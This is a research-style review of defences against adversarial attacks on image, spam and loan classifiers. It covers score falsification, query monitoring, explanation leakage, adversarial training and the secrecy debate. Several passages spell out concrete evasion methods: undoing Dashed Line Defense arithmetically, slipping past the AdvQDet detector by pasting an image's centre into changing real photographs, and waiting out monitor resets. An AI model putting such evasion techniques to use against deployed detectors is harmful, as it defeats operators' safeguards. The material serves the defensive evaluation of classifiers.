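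## Restricting outputs, blurring explanations and monitoring queries

Operators can return less with each prediction (withholding reasoning text is one example), return slightly false values, or return everything and watch for customers whose queries look like an attack. None of these defences moves the decision boundary, so the same adversarial examples still exist and are only harder to find. Robust training, by contrast, reduces their number.

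### Labels only, and rounded scores

Without the scores, an attacker needs about 36 queries to measure the three-feature filter instead of four. The effect is larger on images, where Suya and colleagues found that label-only attacks often fail in cases where attacks with access to every score almost always succeed. Removing the scores also affects honest customers, who may use them to decide which cases a person should check. This is presumably why many image services keep them. Panebianco, D'Onghia and colleagues note in *How stealthy is stealthy?* (2025) that commercial vision services such as api4ai and Clarifai often return scores for the top few classes.

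An attacker who can no longer see the model's scores can switch to a label-only attack or build the adversarial example on a substitute model. GuidedRay, a label-only attack, needs thousands of queries on an undefended ImageNet model if the attacker will accept any wrong class, and more if they want a particular one.

Rounding scores is a milder restriction. Suppose the filter rounds its scores to whole numbers. Raising the third feature by 0.8 changes the score from 1 to 1.4, which the service still reports as 1, so the attacker wrongly concludes that the feature has no effect. If the attacker instead raises each feature separately by 10, the scores are 21, −9 and 6, which reveal all three weights exactly. Steps that large fail on a deep network because the gradient changes along the way, so rounding hinders the attacker more on a deep network.

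Rounding hinders an attacker most when the service returns probabilities and the model is very confident. If a two-class model is 99.9 per cent sure, the probability rounded to two decimals is 1.00, and it stays at 1.00 until the true value falls below 99.5 per cent. On the scale of the raw score, that is about a quarter of the way to the boundary. The attacker has to cover this stretch without feedback, for example with the large random steps of Square Attack, before the returned scores start to change.

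### Scores that mislead the search

A service can also keep the label correct and falsify the scores. Score-based attacks try to shrink the margin, the top class's score minus the runner-up's. An earlier defence called AAA (for "Adversarial Attack on Attackers") divides the range of margins into intervals and, within each one, makes the reported margin rise as the true margin falls, so that a better adversarial candidate looks worse. An attacker who suspects this can look for higher margins instead.

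Fu, Guo and Luo (2026), in *Dashed Line Defense*, try to mislead the search in both directions. Their defence also uses intervals, with a length of 6 in their experiments. For a true margin m between 0 and 6, it reports either

1.8 + 0.7m or 1.8 − 0.3m,

and switches between the two rules every 0.12. Higher intervals work the same way, shifted up by 6 each time.

| True margin | Reported margin |
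|---|---|
| 5.00 | 0.30 |
| 3.05 | 0.89 |
| 2.95 | 3.87 |
| 2.80 | 0.96 |
| 2.00 | 3.20 |

An attacker who has reached an input with a true margin of 3.05 sees a margin of 0.89. The three better inputs in the table all look worse, so the attacker rejects them. The attacker would, however, accept the input with a true margin of 5.00, which is further from the boundary.

Fu and colleagues tested this on 1,000 ImageNet photographs that the model had classified correctly. The attacker could change each colour value by up to 0.05 of the full scale and send up to 2,500 queries, and any wrong class would do. Besides the ordinary Square Attack, they tried three versions adapted to the defences. One reverses direction whenever it gets stuck, one accepts a worse input with a fixed probability, and one accepts a worse input with a probability that falls over time (simulated annealing). The table gives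 the remaining accuracy of one of their three models, a WideResNet-50.

| Attack | No defence | Noise added to inputs | AAA, straight slopes | AAA, wavy slopes | Dashed Line Defense |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary | 1.6% | 53.3% | 73.4% | 52.4% | 72.3% |
| reversing | 5.9% | 55.7% | 22.2% | 36.8% | 71.9% |
| fixed exploration | 36.4% | 53.1% | 70.8% | 55.8% | 64.8% |
| simulated annealing | 58.1% | 56.2% | 61.9% | 55.9% | 60.9% |

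Dashed Line Defense has the highest worst-row accuracy of the four defences, at 60.9 per cent, but the attack in that row, simulated annealing, is weak. It leaves even the undefended model with 58.1 per cent accuracy, so the defence adds less than three points against it. The result is little evidence of how the defence would perform against a competent adapted attack.

A much better tactic seems to be available. An attacker can tell which of the two rules produced a reported margin, although Fu and colleagues argue otherwise, because within this interval the first rule always gives values of 1.8 or more and the second gives values of 1.8 or less. An attacker who sees 0.89 therefore knows that the second rule applied, and calculates (1.8 − 0.89)/0.3, or about 3.05. The same method works in every interval, because the intervals' reported ranges do not overlap. Anyone who knows the interval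 length and the slopes can undo the defence with one line of arithmetic and run the ordinary attack, which left the model with 1.6 per cent accuracy. An attacker who does not know these settings could probably estimate them by moving an input in very small steps and watching the reported margin switch between two slopes. None of the four tactics in the experiment uses this approach.

*Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence that is harder to invert. For each query, the service calculates how the model's outputs respond to the input. It then searches for a list of probabilities close to the original that keeps the top label but implies a misleading gradient. The attacker cannot reverse this calculation without the model's derivatives.

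On CIFAR-10, this cut the success rate of Square Attack within 1,000 queries from 99 to 31 per cent when the attack could change every colour value by up to 0.05. With an ℓ2 budget of 1.0, the rate fell from 88 to 4 per cent. On ImageNet, the attack still succeeded against a vision transformer in 34 per cent of cases, and AAA did better there, at 27 per cent. The successful attacks on CIFAR-10 with the ℓ∞ budget of 0.05 took only 11 queries on average. The first few random squares were enough to make the model misclassify these images, so misleading the later search cannot protect them.

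The misdirection is also only partial. Over ten attack runs on CIFAR-10, the apparent gradient deviated from the true one by 25 to 28 degrees on average. An attacker who follows a direction 28 degrees off keeps 88 per cent of the effect of following the true gradient, and misjudges about 16 per cent of small random steps. On ImageNet, many deviations were near 50 degrees, which disrupts the attack more, but following the apparent gradient still lowers the margin. Some of the protection may come from another source, perhaps jumps between the separately calculated answers.

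Javeri and colleagues tested two adapted attacks on the vision transformer. The first averaged ten responses to the same query and succeeded 24 per cent of the time. This hardly tests the defence, which is deterministic and gives the same response all ten times. The second, which reverses direction when it stalls, succeeded 30 per cent of the time, compared with 41 per cent against AAA. The ordinary Square Attack had already reached 34 per cent against the same defended model. If the budgets were equal, the adapted attacks were weaker than the one they were meant to improve on, and 30 per cent is not the worst case.

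Both methods preserve the predicted label, so neither affects accuracy, but they distort the scores that some customers use. A hospital that sends uncertain cases to a specialist, for example, could not use such scores. With two classes, true margins of 3.05 and 2.95 both correspond to probabilities of about 95 per cent, but under Dashed Line Defense the service would report 71 and 98 per cent. Gradient confusion changed the probabilities by 0.58 in total on average, as much as moving 29 percentage points from one class to the others. This was the largest distortion of the five defences that Javeri and colleagues compared. Gradient confusion also adds about 15 per cent to the time per prediction.

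Altering a model's scores can never protect it better than withholding them, because an attacker can ignore the scores. Fu and colleagues say that their defence neither helps nor harms against label-only attacks. GuidedRay, using only labels, succeeded on 68 per cent of ImageNet images with 1,000 queries and a smaller perturbation budget of 0.03. That is about twice Square Attack's success rate against the transformer with confused gradients. The models differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that many attackers would do best to ignore altered scores.

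### Matching each query against earlier ones

In query monitoring, also called stateful defence, the operator records past queries and compares each new one with them. This can detect label-only and score-based attacks, because these attacks send long series of nearly identical inputs, which ordinary customers rarely do.

An attack's inputs are similar but not identical, so an exact comparison finds no matches. Blacklight, a system from 2022, first rounds the pixel values coarsely, so that a small change to the image leaves most of them the same. It then computes hashes (short codes that differ completely if anything in their source differs) for many overlapping stretches of the rounded image and stores a selection as a fingerprint. Blacklight flags an image that shares many hashes with an earlier one, because steps of the same attack do so and unrelated photographs share almost none.

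Feng and colleagues (2023) broke Blacklight and several similar systems in *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure Against Black-Box Attacks*. If the detector flags a step, their attacker tries different kinds of step until they find one the detector tends to miss, then continues the search with that kind. For Square Attack, this can mean changing many squares at once instead of one.

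Newer detectors claimed to stop this adapted attack completely. Ali, Azad and colleagues, in *On Evaluating Stateful Defence Models against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, examined three of them:

- GWAD looks at the changes between consecutive queries and classifies the pattern they form.
- QPA groups similar queries into graphs and flags graphs with a suspicious structure. It needs about 18 queries to notice Square Attack on ImageNet.
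- AdvQDet turns each image into a vector with a version of CLIP that its developers trained to give altered copies of an image similar vectors. It notices an attack after about three queries, and answers flagged queries with the stored prediction for the most similar earlier image, so the attacker learns nothing new.

On CIFAR-10, the detector GWAD flagged under 1 per cent of the unmodified Square Attack's queries, and the attack succeeded on more than 99 per cent of images with a budget of 0.05. QPA limited the attack to a 1 per cent success rate in tests that measured changes by ℓ2 size. But with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05, the success rate was 32.5 per cent, or 59.5 per cent if the attacker changed 150 squares per step.

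AdvQDet resisted both Square Attack and Feng and colleagues' method. The ordinary attack succeeded on 4.5 per cent of photographs, always with the first query, when AdvQDet had no earlier query to compare it with. To get past the detector, Ali and colleagues cut out the centre of the photograph, about half its area, and pasted it into a different photograph of a snowmobile or snowplough for every query. The detector receives a new picture each time, while the attacker keeps improving the same centre. Once the model errs, the attacker continues to raise its confidence in the wrong class so that the error survives when the original border is restored at the end. The borders have to be real photographs, because AdvQDet flagged more than 99 per cent of queries when random noise surrounded the centre.

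The next table gives the share of 200 ImageNet photographs on which this attack had succeeded after repeated runs from new random starting points. In the last column, the service also randomly crops and resizes every image before classifying it.

| Runs | Budget | AdvQDet | AdvQDet with random cropping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 21.0% | 11.0% |
| 10 | 0.05 | 39.0% | 21.5% |
| 16 | 0.07 | 54.0% | 35.0% |
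| 22 | 0.09 | 75.5% | 49.0% |

Cropping removes part of the changing border and leaves the unchanging centre, which makes the queries look alike again. The largest reduction is 26.5 percentage points, in the last row, where the attacker has almost twice the budget that AdvQDet's developers assumed. At the budget they assumed, the reduction is 10 to 17.5 points. The attacker can recover some of this loss by using 5,000 queries instead of 700, a smaller centre and more averaging. With these changes, a single run against the cropped version succeeded on 17 per cent of photographs instead of 11.

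These success rates apply when a flagged query leads to nothing worse than a useless answer. In the single run against AdvQDet without cropping, the detector flagged 41 per cent of queries, or about 280 of the 700 for each photograph. If an operator closed accounts after ten flags, the attacker would need dozens of accounts per photograph. Against QPA, a similar attack triggered only about 18 flags per run and succeeded on 34.5 per cent of photographs.

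Closing accounts is reasonable only if honest customers seldom trigger the alarm. Ali and colleagues tested AdvQDet on German traffic signs and measured how often a sign triggered an alarm because it resembled a different kind of sign. For 30 km/h signs, the rate was 91 per cent at one similarity threshold and 32 per cent at a stricter one. For 80 km/h signs, it was still 73 per cent at the stricter threshold. AdvQDet responds to a match with the prediction stored for the earlier image, so a driver-assistance company could receive the speed limit from another customer's photograph.

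A defender also can't keep query records indefinitely. Storing the vectors for a million users with 100 queries each takes about 95 gigabytes, and QPA's proposed design clears its graphs every 24 hours. An attacker who is detected can stop, wait for the reset and begin again from a new random start, which is why the repeated runs in the table matter.

Monitoring cannot stop an attacker who builds the adversarial example on a substitute, since the service receives only the finished input. Explanations also weaken monitoring, because they reduce the number of queries an attack needs. If the service returns the input gradient, an attacker using the fast gradient sign method needs one query before the final attempt, and even AdvQDet needs about three queries to detect an attack. Oksuz and colleagues likewise argue that the more each response reveals to someone copying a model, the less an operator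 can rely on counting queries. An attacker can also spread queries over several accounts.

Some detectors inspect each image for traces of an attack instead of using the history of queries. Panebianco and colleagues trained a classifier on the spatial frequencies in images, meaning how quickly brightness and colour vary across them. It scored 0.96 at separating Square Attack's output from untouched photographs, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It scored 0.50 on their own attack, which blurs its gradient estimates before using them.

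### Less informative explanations

An operator who wants to keep explanations can make them shorter, vaguer or noisier. Shorter explanations are often better for the reader too. If the three-feature filter shows only the largest entry of its gradient, (2, 0, 0), a person still learns which feature mattered most. An attacker learns the same thing and can evade the filter by lowering that feature by 0.5, compared with a size of 0.44 for the best ℓ2 change with full knowledge. Showing few features protects a model only if its weights are spread evenly. If a few features have most of the weight, showing them with their signs reveals most of the gradient's direction.

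Repeated queries can also reveal the hidden features. A feature's SHAP value depends on how far the feature is from its average, so an attacker who knows the averages can set the leading feature to its average, which makes its SHAP value zero, and query again. For x = (1, 0.5, 1), the filter would report 1 for the first feature, then −0.5 for the second, then −0.25 for the third, so three queries would recover the full explanation.

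Removing the signs works better, but it delays an attacker more than it stops one. In experiments by Quan and colleagues, unsigned gradients barely helped an attacker who could see the model's scores after 1,000 queries, but more than doubled the success rate by 8,000. Without signs, honest readers also can't tell whether a high value counted for or against them. A loan applicant needs to know this, though a doctor checking whether a model looked at the tumour or at the edge of the scan may not.

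Adding noise to explanations is a poor defense because it makes them useless to human readers before it makes them useless to attackers. Suppose a service adds independent noise to every entry of a 3,072-feature gradient, and the noise vector is ten times as long as the gradient. A typical entry is then almost pure noise, and nobody could read off which features mattered. But the attacker uses all the entries together, and the noisy vector still has a cosine of 0.1 with the true gradient. An attacker who sees only scores would have to test about 31 random directions to get an equally good estimate. Averaging 100 such explanations raises the cosine to 0.71. The noise would have to be about 55 times as long as the gradient for one noisy explanation to help the attacker no more than testing one random direction. The service can prevent averaging by returning the same noise whenever it sees the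 same input, but the attacker can get around this by changing one pixel slightly each time.

The measured effects of noise come from attacks other than evasion, and they depend on the kind of noise. Oksuz and colleagues report a study of model copying in which small deliberate distortions of the explanations changed the copy's accuracy by only 0.49 to 0.65 percentage points.

Counterfactuals also resist blurring, because a blurred counterfactual is correct only if it still gets the other decision, and it then gives the attacker an input that passes. If the filter answers "lower the first feature by between 0.5 and 1", the attacker lowers it by 1. The service can make the attacker change the feature more than necessary, but an honest applicant who follows the advice will do the same.

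A limit on explanations per customer suits services where each person has one case. A loan applicant may need two or three explanations, while a developer looking for errors may need thousands, so a single limit cannot serve both (a later section discusses access by role). Even a tight limit does little to protect a simple model, because one gradient or one closest counterfactual reveals it. For a network of any size, four gradients are enough for four steps of projected gradient descent.

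Defences also have to cover all the outputs together. Oksuz and colleagues describe a defence called MemGuard that falsifies scores to hide which records were in the training data. Attackers who used the feature attributions instead still did well, because MemGuard does not alter them. Evasion defences would have the same problem. SHAP values add up to the score minus a constant, so a service that ran Dashed Line Defense on its scores but returned unaltered SHAP values would reveal the scores it had disguised.

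### What privacy results say about evasion

The most encouraging figures for protected explanations come from research on membership inference, in which an attacker tries to tell whether a particular record was in the training data. DeepLeak, a study of 15 explanation methods cited by Oksuz and colleagues, found that clipping, masking and adding noise reduced this leakage by 46.5 to 95 per cent, while lowering usefulness by at most 3.3 per cent on average. It would be a mistake to expect the same results against evasion.

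*Explaining the Model, Protecting Your Data* (Huang, Pawelczyk and Lakkaraju, 2024) describes attacks that use explanations to infer whether a record was in the training data. The attacks reduce each explanation to one number, either the variance of its entries or its overall size, because models tend to be less sensitive to small changes in records they were trained on. A service could defeat the version based on the ℓ2 norm by rescaling every explanation to length 1. This would not hinder an evasion attacker, who needs only the explanation's direction, which rescaling preserves.

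Huang and colleagues defend their models with differential privacy, which adds randomness during training so that the trained model hardly depends on any single record. Their attacks became much less successful, and the models stayed accurate. But the trained model still has a gradient at every input, and the service still returns that gradient exactly. Oksuz and colleagues note that such a model can still be copied.

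Differential privacy can help protect a model from being copied when it is applied to the explanation itself. In one study that Oksuz and colleagues describe, an attacker with counterfactuals from a differentially private generator copied the model little better than an attacker with none, and the counterfactuals kept some of their value as advice. Evasion should also be harder with a worse copy, but the study measured how well the copies agreed with the target, not evasion.

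### Five ways to get an explanation

Every measure so far applies to what the service sends to the customer who made the query. Being that customer is one of five ways an attacker can get an explanation, according to Oksuz and colleagues. They wrote their scheme for privacy attacks and model copying, but it also applies to evasion with small changes.

| How the attacker gets it | What helps | What does not |
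|---|---|---|
| the service returns it for the attacker's own query | shorter or unsigned explanations, limits per customer, switching explanations off | protecting only the scores |
| the attacker computes it from predictions or from a substitute | returning less with predictions, query monitoring (against computing it from predictions) | switching explanations off |
| another customer's report leaks | encryption, access checks, short storage times | limits on queries |
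| a developer or auditor has internal access | narrow permissions, records of use | anything at the public interface |
| the owner has published a simplified global model | testing it before publication | anything done later |

Disabling the explanation endpoint helps less than hoped because of the case in the second row. In Panebianco and colleagues' attack, for example, the attacker trains their own network on a similar task, computes a Grad-CAM heat map on it, and uses the map to decide where in the photograph to look for useful changes. The target returns only the score of the class the attacker wants. The attack made a target with a quite different design from the attacker's network mistake cats for dogs. However, it needed more queries than Square Attack, so the experiment shows that an attack guided by the attacker's own heat map can work, but not that the map saves queries.

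Switching off explanations protects a model less if the service still returns scores, because an attacker can use those scores to compute LIME or SHAP values. An attacker who gets only labels can hardly do this near the original input. Removing explanations but keeping detailed scores therefore harms honest customers more than a determined attacker.

The third row matters less for evasion than for privacy. A leaked report on somebody else's photograph describes a deep network's behaviour near that photograph, which is little help with other inputs. With a linear model, though, any one customer's report contains the weights used for every customer. The last row is the most permanent, because a published global model is a ready-made substitute that the attacker can study indefinitely without querying the service.

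### Making the gradient less useful

All these defences assume that an attacker who finds the right direction will succeed. On the three-feature filter, the smallest ℓ2 change that gets x past has size 0.44. An attacker limited to a change of size 0.2 can lower the score only from 1 to 0.54, even knowing the weights exactly, so the filter still flags the input. Adversarial training aims to push the boundary away from ordinary inputs, so that fewer of them have an adversarial example within the attacker's limit, whatever the attacker knows.

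White-box attacks succeeded on about a quarter of the images against the most robust single model that Djilani and colleagues tested. That is the highest success rate an attacker could expect from current attacks using leaked gradients or even leaked weights. Transfer attacks hardly ever worked on the same model, so hiding its gradient still matters. Robust training greatly lowers the total risk, but disclosure still adds to it.

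Adversarial training lowers accuracy on unaltered images. On the RobustBench leaderboard, an adversarially trained ResNet-50 from 2020 classifies about 64 per cent of unaltered ImageNet photographs correctly and about 35 per cent under attack, while an ordinary ResNet-50 classifies about 76 per cent of the unaltered photographs correctly. Larger models and more training data have narrowed this gap. On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8/255, Bartoldson and colleagues reported in 2024 that their best model kept 74 per cent accuracy under AutoAttack. They also predicted that, with further scaling, accuracy under attack would level off at around 90 per cent, partly because some altered images no longer show their original class even to people. Newer models may have passed 74 per cent.

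Adversarial training takes a lot of computation and, according to Fu and colleagues, often carries over badly to kinds of attack absent from training. This limits its use outside image recognition. A developer can train a model to ignore changes of 4/255 in a pixel's value because no correct decision depends on them. There is no equivalent threshold for a spammer who adds the word "tyson" or a borrower who moves 3,000 euros to a new card. In those cases, the defender has to choose features that are hard to change without changing the underlying facts. Explanations of a model that relies on such features are less useful to an attacker.

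## Whether secrecy protects a classifier

Most of the defences in the previous section rest on the argument that an attacker who knows less needs more queries, takes more risks and fails more often. The experiments so far mostly support it. The standard objection comes from cryptography. In 1883, Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should stay secure even when the enemy knows exactly how it works, as long as the key, a short secret that the users can change, stays hidden.

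Kerckhoffs's principle is justified in practice because designs leak and are hard to replace, and because outsiders find flaws in a public design that its makers miss. Both reasons apply to classifiers. Researchers reverse-engineered Cylance's encrypted model, and defences that masked the gradient seemed strong until outsiders examined them.

A classifier's weights are a poor equivalent of a cipher's key. The operator can replace the weights only by training again, and the new model will probably make many of the same errors, whereas a new cipher key has nothing in common with the old one. A classifier's answers also reveal something about its weights, while a good cipher reveals nothing useful about its key in normal use.

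Cryptography also differs in having public ciphers that nobody knows how to break, so a cipher designer who relies on secrecy is turning down a better option. Nobody has a photograph classifier that secure. Kerckhoffs's principle is therefore sound advice on how to test a classifier, since the operator should know how well it performs once attackers know its secrets. The operator can follow this advice without disclosing the secrets, and Kerckhoffs did not call for disclosure.

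### Knowing whether a model is defended

*On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, by Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum, measures what an attacker gains from a single fact: whether the target has any defence against adversarial examples. The researchers ran nine transfer attacks on 181 models, using 18 of them as substitutes and the rest as targets. The attacker could cause any wrong class, with RobustBench's usual budgets of 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet. Fenaux and colleagues give these average shares of misclassified images:

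| Target | No attack | Undefended substitute | Defended substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, undefended | 6.0% | 77.4% | 25.3% |
| CIFAR-10, defended | 12.3% | 14.8% | 20.4% |
| ImageNet, undefended | 24.2% | 57.4% | 31.3% |
| ImageNet, defended | 28.3% | 30.0% | 32.3% |

The first row shows how many errors ordinary models share. An operator who replaced a leaked CIFAR-10 model with another undefended one would still be badly exposed to attacks built on the leaked copy.

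The table also shows that attackers do better when their substitute matches the target. On CIFAR-10, a defended substitute lowers a defended target's accuracy by 8.1 points, and an undefended one lowers it by only 2.5. So it seems the defender should keep secret whether the target is defended. To measure how much secrecy helps, the researchers compared two games. In the simultaneous game, the defender picks a defended or undefended target and the attacker picks a substitute without seeing the choice. In the sequential game, the attacker sees the defender's choice first.

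For one of the strongest attacks, VNI-FGSM, the shares of misclassified ImageNet photographs are:

| | Undefended target | Defended target |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended substitute | 58.16% | 30.01% |
| Defended substitute | 34.84% | 36.41% |

In the sequential game, the defender does best with a defended target. The attacker then uses a defended substitute, and the model gets 36.41 per cent of the photographs wrong. In the simultaneous game, the defender can do slightly better by using an undefended target 21.5 per cent of the time. The error rate is then 36.07 per cent whichever substitute the attacker uses, so secrecy lowers it by 0.34 percentage points.

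The effect is similarly small for the other attacks. Secrecy helps the defender against five of the nine attacks on CIFAR-10, by 0.46 points on average, and against six on ImageNet, by 0.33 points. Averaged over all nine attacks, including those where secrecy made no difference, the benefit is about 0.25 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.22 on ImageNet. If the attacker can also choose the attack, secrecy gives no benefit on CIFAR-10 and a benefit of 0.18 points on ImageNet, or about nine of the 5,000 test photographs.

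Most of this gain also comes from the undefended target's lower error rate on unaltered photographs, rather than from confusing the attacker. That lower rate makes the undefended target look attractive in the bottom row of the table, even though the attack adds 10.6 points of error to it and only 8.1 to the defended one. If we count only the errors that the attacks add, the benefit of secrecy disappears in seven of the eleven cases and is at most 0.27 points in the rest.

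Fenaux and colleagues conclude that transparency can be at odds with security, and treat their result as an indicator of the general trade-off. The effect is in the direction they claim, but it is small enough to give them little support. Their sequential game also forces the defender to commit to one kind of model. A defender who published the probability of using each kind, including 21.5 per cent for an undefended model, and hid only which one was running would still hold the attacker to 36.07 per cent. This is close to what Kerckhoffs had in mind, because the design is public and the secret is a random draw that the operator can repeat.

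Secrecy can help an operator far more when the operator has made a bad choice. If an attacker wrongly assumes that an undefended CIFAR-10 model is defended, the attack adds 19.3 points of error instead of 71.4. This protection is lost once the attacker tries both substitutes, but some attackers get only one attempt. The study also assumes throughout that the weights stay secret and that the operator limits queries, so its small numbers don't measure how much publishing weights, scores or explanations would help an attacker.

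### When people adapt to the rule

The people who change their inputs to a lender's or school's classifier are the applicants it judges, and unlike spammers, many of them deserve a favourable decision. Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, model this as a game. The decision-maker publishes a rule f, and an applicant with features x can then change them to y at a cost c(x, y). Acceptance is worth +1 and refusal −1, so the applicant makes the change if it turns a refusal into an acceptance and costs less than 2. The decision-maker wants to give each applicant the decision that their original features deserved.

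Hardt and colleagues give the example of the number of books in a pupil's home, which predicts success at school. Parents who know that a school counts books can fill the attic with unread ones. Hardt and colleagues give an efficient algorithm that gets close to the best possible accuracy when the cost of moving from one state to another is roughly the difference between a value assigned to each. For costs in general, even approximating the best rule is NP-hard. They tested the algorithm on spam reviews from a Brazilian social network, where it beat a standard classifier even when there was little gaming and the cost function was only roughly right.

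The same paper calls secrecy "not a robust solution", because rules leak and outsiders can learn them from decisions. But it says secrecy may sometimes be necessary for good accuracy.

Suppose 100 loan applicants each have a single score, spread evenly from 0 to 100, and those with 50 or more will repay. Everyone can raise their score by up to 10 points without becoming more likely to repay, and will do so if they think it will get them the loan.

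| Threshold | What applicants believe | Wrongly accepted | Wrongly refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50, published | 50 | 10 | 0 |
| 60, published | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| 60, hidden | 59 | 0 | 10 |
| 60, hidden | 65 | 0 | 5 |
| 50, hidden | 55 | 5 | 0 |
| 50, hidden | 45 | 0 | 0 |

A published threshold of 60 works perfectly because applicants with 50 to 60 points can reach it and those below 50 cannot. If the lender hides it and applicants guess 59, those between 49 and 59 raise their scores to 59 and are refused. Those between 59 and 60 think they are safe, do nothing, and are refused too. Because of a one-point error, the lender refuses all ten of the good applicants who needed to raise their scores.

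Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, call this loss the price of opacity. It is the error rate when applicants respond to their own estimate of the rule, minus the error rate when they respond to the published rule. Ghalme and colleagues prove that everyone whose outcome changes under secrecy goes from acceptance to refusal. If the published rule is wrong about a share e of people, secrecy can correct at most that share, so it adds more errors than it corrects if it changes the outcome for more than a share 2e.

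In a simulation with normally distributed scores, the price was about 50 percentage points when applicants had seen only a few decisions, and it levelled off at about 30 as they saw more. These figures are high partly because applicants could move their scores by two standard deviations, which forced the decision-maker to set a threshold that hardly anyone met without moving.

The researchers also used 20,222 loan applications from the lending platform Prosper. Hiding the rule raised the classifier's error by about 9 points when applicants learned from a handful of other people's decisions, and still by about 4 when each had seen 4,096. With few examples, roughly half of the applicants who deserved approval were denied because the rule was hidden. Applicants with few social connections on the platform had less to learn from. However, the experiment treated the platform's own risk scores as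 the correct answers and simulated the applicants' behaviour, so it does not show how real borrowers respond.

The result is about a decision-maker who raises the threshold in anticipation of gaming and then hides it. The last row of the table shows the opposite case, in which a lender keeps the natural threshold of 50, hides it and makes no mistakes because applicants guess too low. Ghalme and colleagues acknowledge that the price can be negative, and that a naive, secretive decision-maker can beat the best transparent one. The error counts also leave out the effort that ten creditworthy people have to spend, under the published threshold of 60, on a change that helps no one.

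Economic theory also offers results in favour of secrecy. In *AI in Action*, Waizmann (2025) models a firm whose algorithm learns from consumers who adapt to it. The algorithm learns the firm's best policy and maximises long-run profit if its inputs are hidden from consumers, but not if it is transparent. This doesn't contradict Ghalme and colleagues, who study hiding a fixed rule rather than the inputs to a learning algorithm, and look at accuracy rather than profit. Whether hiding a rule helps the decision-maker depends on what people believe about the rule, and hiding it makes those beliefs harder to predict.

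### The legal dispute over gaming

Legal scholars have had a similar argument, without mathematics. In *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy*, Cofone and Strandburg (2019) quote several defenders of secrecy but disagree with them. William Stuntz wrote in 2006 that there was "something deeply crazy" about debating police tactics in public while terrorists listened. Kroll and colleagues think that the rules for choosing tax returns to audit, or passengers to search, may have to stay partly secret. Sandvig and colleagues point out that disclosure could help spammers, and that even Reddit, which published most of its code, kept secret the part that protects its voting system from bots.

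Cofone and Strandburg reply that socially harmful gaming is possible only under fairly narrow conditions. The rule must rely on a proxy that is loosely tied to what the decision-maker cares about, people must be able to change that proxy in practice, and the change must lead to a wrong decision. Most people cannot edit a credit bureau's records, so they would have to change the behaviour that the records describe. If they do this by paying off debt, the lender should benefit. Complex models are also hard to game, because a person who knows the inputs still may not know how the model combines them.

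They add that disclosure can be partial, and that decision-makers can often choose proxies that are harder to game instead of hiding weak ones. Strandburg told NYU Law that the two had suspected that the gaming argument sometimes served "as an excuse" to avoid a debate about trade secrets.

Their conditions help sort the cases in this report. In the loan example, the lender could safely publish that total debt counts, but publishing the penalty for keeping debt on one card would encourage people to open a second card. The argument is much weaker for spam, malware and images, where the attacker writes the whole input. Complexity also offers less protection once a service returns counterfactuals, because the service has worked out the combination for the applicant. Stuntz writes about terrorists and Cofone and Strandburg write about borrowers, and these cases are different enough that both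 sides can be right about their own examples.

### What real attackers do

All of this assumes that attackers would use the information. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, doubt that many do. They searched a public database of AI incidents and found none that they could trace to adversarial examples or gradients. They then examined phishing pages from a security company's working detector, which had been uncertain about some 9,000 samples in July 2022. Most of these samples were unlike anything in the training data. Among a small number of the others, they found tricks known for decades.

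In a 2021 contest to get phishing pages past a detector, the winning team used 320 queries and the third-placed team used 608. Both relied only on their knowledge of phishing, so hiding weights or gradients would not have hindered them. Apruzzese and colleagues also describe Facebook's spam defences, which combine machine learning with other methods in several layers. The early layers block attacks that send many queries, and the verdict comes with a delay, so a spammer may not learn which layer or message caused it.

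This evidence is suggestive, but it could miss gradient attacks. The best ones aim for a confident wrong answer, so they are unlikely to be among the samples that a detector is uncertain about. An incident database likewise contains only what somebody noticed and reported. Apruzzese and colleagues concede in their slides that they can't settle whether real attackers compute gradients, writing, "We cannot prove it (yet)."

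*Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 271 people who work with AI in industry about how much access outsiders have to their systems. Only 4.1 per cent described a system that gave third parties the access needed for white-box evasion, compared with 34.6 per cent for black-box evasion. The survey also asked how many queries outsiders could send. The last column sorts 11 published black-box attacks by the smallest number of queries each needed.

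| Queries open to third parties | Share of respondents | Published attacks that need this many |
|---|---|---|
| none | 36.5% | – |
| fewer than 100 | 15.5% | 2 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 4.8% | 8 |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7.4% | 1 |
| more than 100,000 | 1.1% | – |
| unlimited | 15.6% | – |
| no answer | 19.1% | – |

Most attacks in the comparison were designed for a range of query limits that respondents reported less often than any other except the very highest. Grosse and colleagues conclude that researchers assume attackers have too much access. But an attack that needs a few hundred queries also works wherever queries are unlimited, so the mismatch between research and practice is smaller than the middle rows suggest. The survey counts a company's clients as insiders, so its figures for third parties probably understate what a paying customer can do.

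The second row matters most for explanations. A limit of 100 queries stops nearly all label-only attacks on an image classifier, but may not stop an attacker who receives input gradients. The survey's access patterns cover training data, queries, weights and outputs, but do not show how many of these services return explanations.

Later work has mostly accepted the view of Apruzzese and colleagues without adding much direct evidence. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) argues that gradient attacks on network intrusion detectors are impractical because outsiders cannot see or query the model, and the features constrain one another. It considers blind changes a more realistic threat because they need no knowledge of the model. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) suggests that a real attacker might try random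 changes and keep the best, which requires feedback but no gradients. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews supposedly real-world attacks, mostly from MITRE's catalogue, and notes that academics carried out some of them without malicious intent. The Proofpoint and Cylance cases are similar, since security researchers found both.

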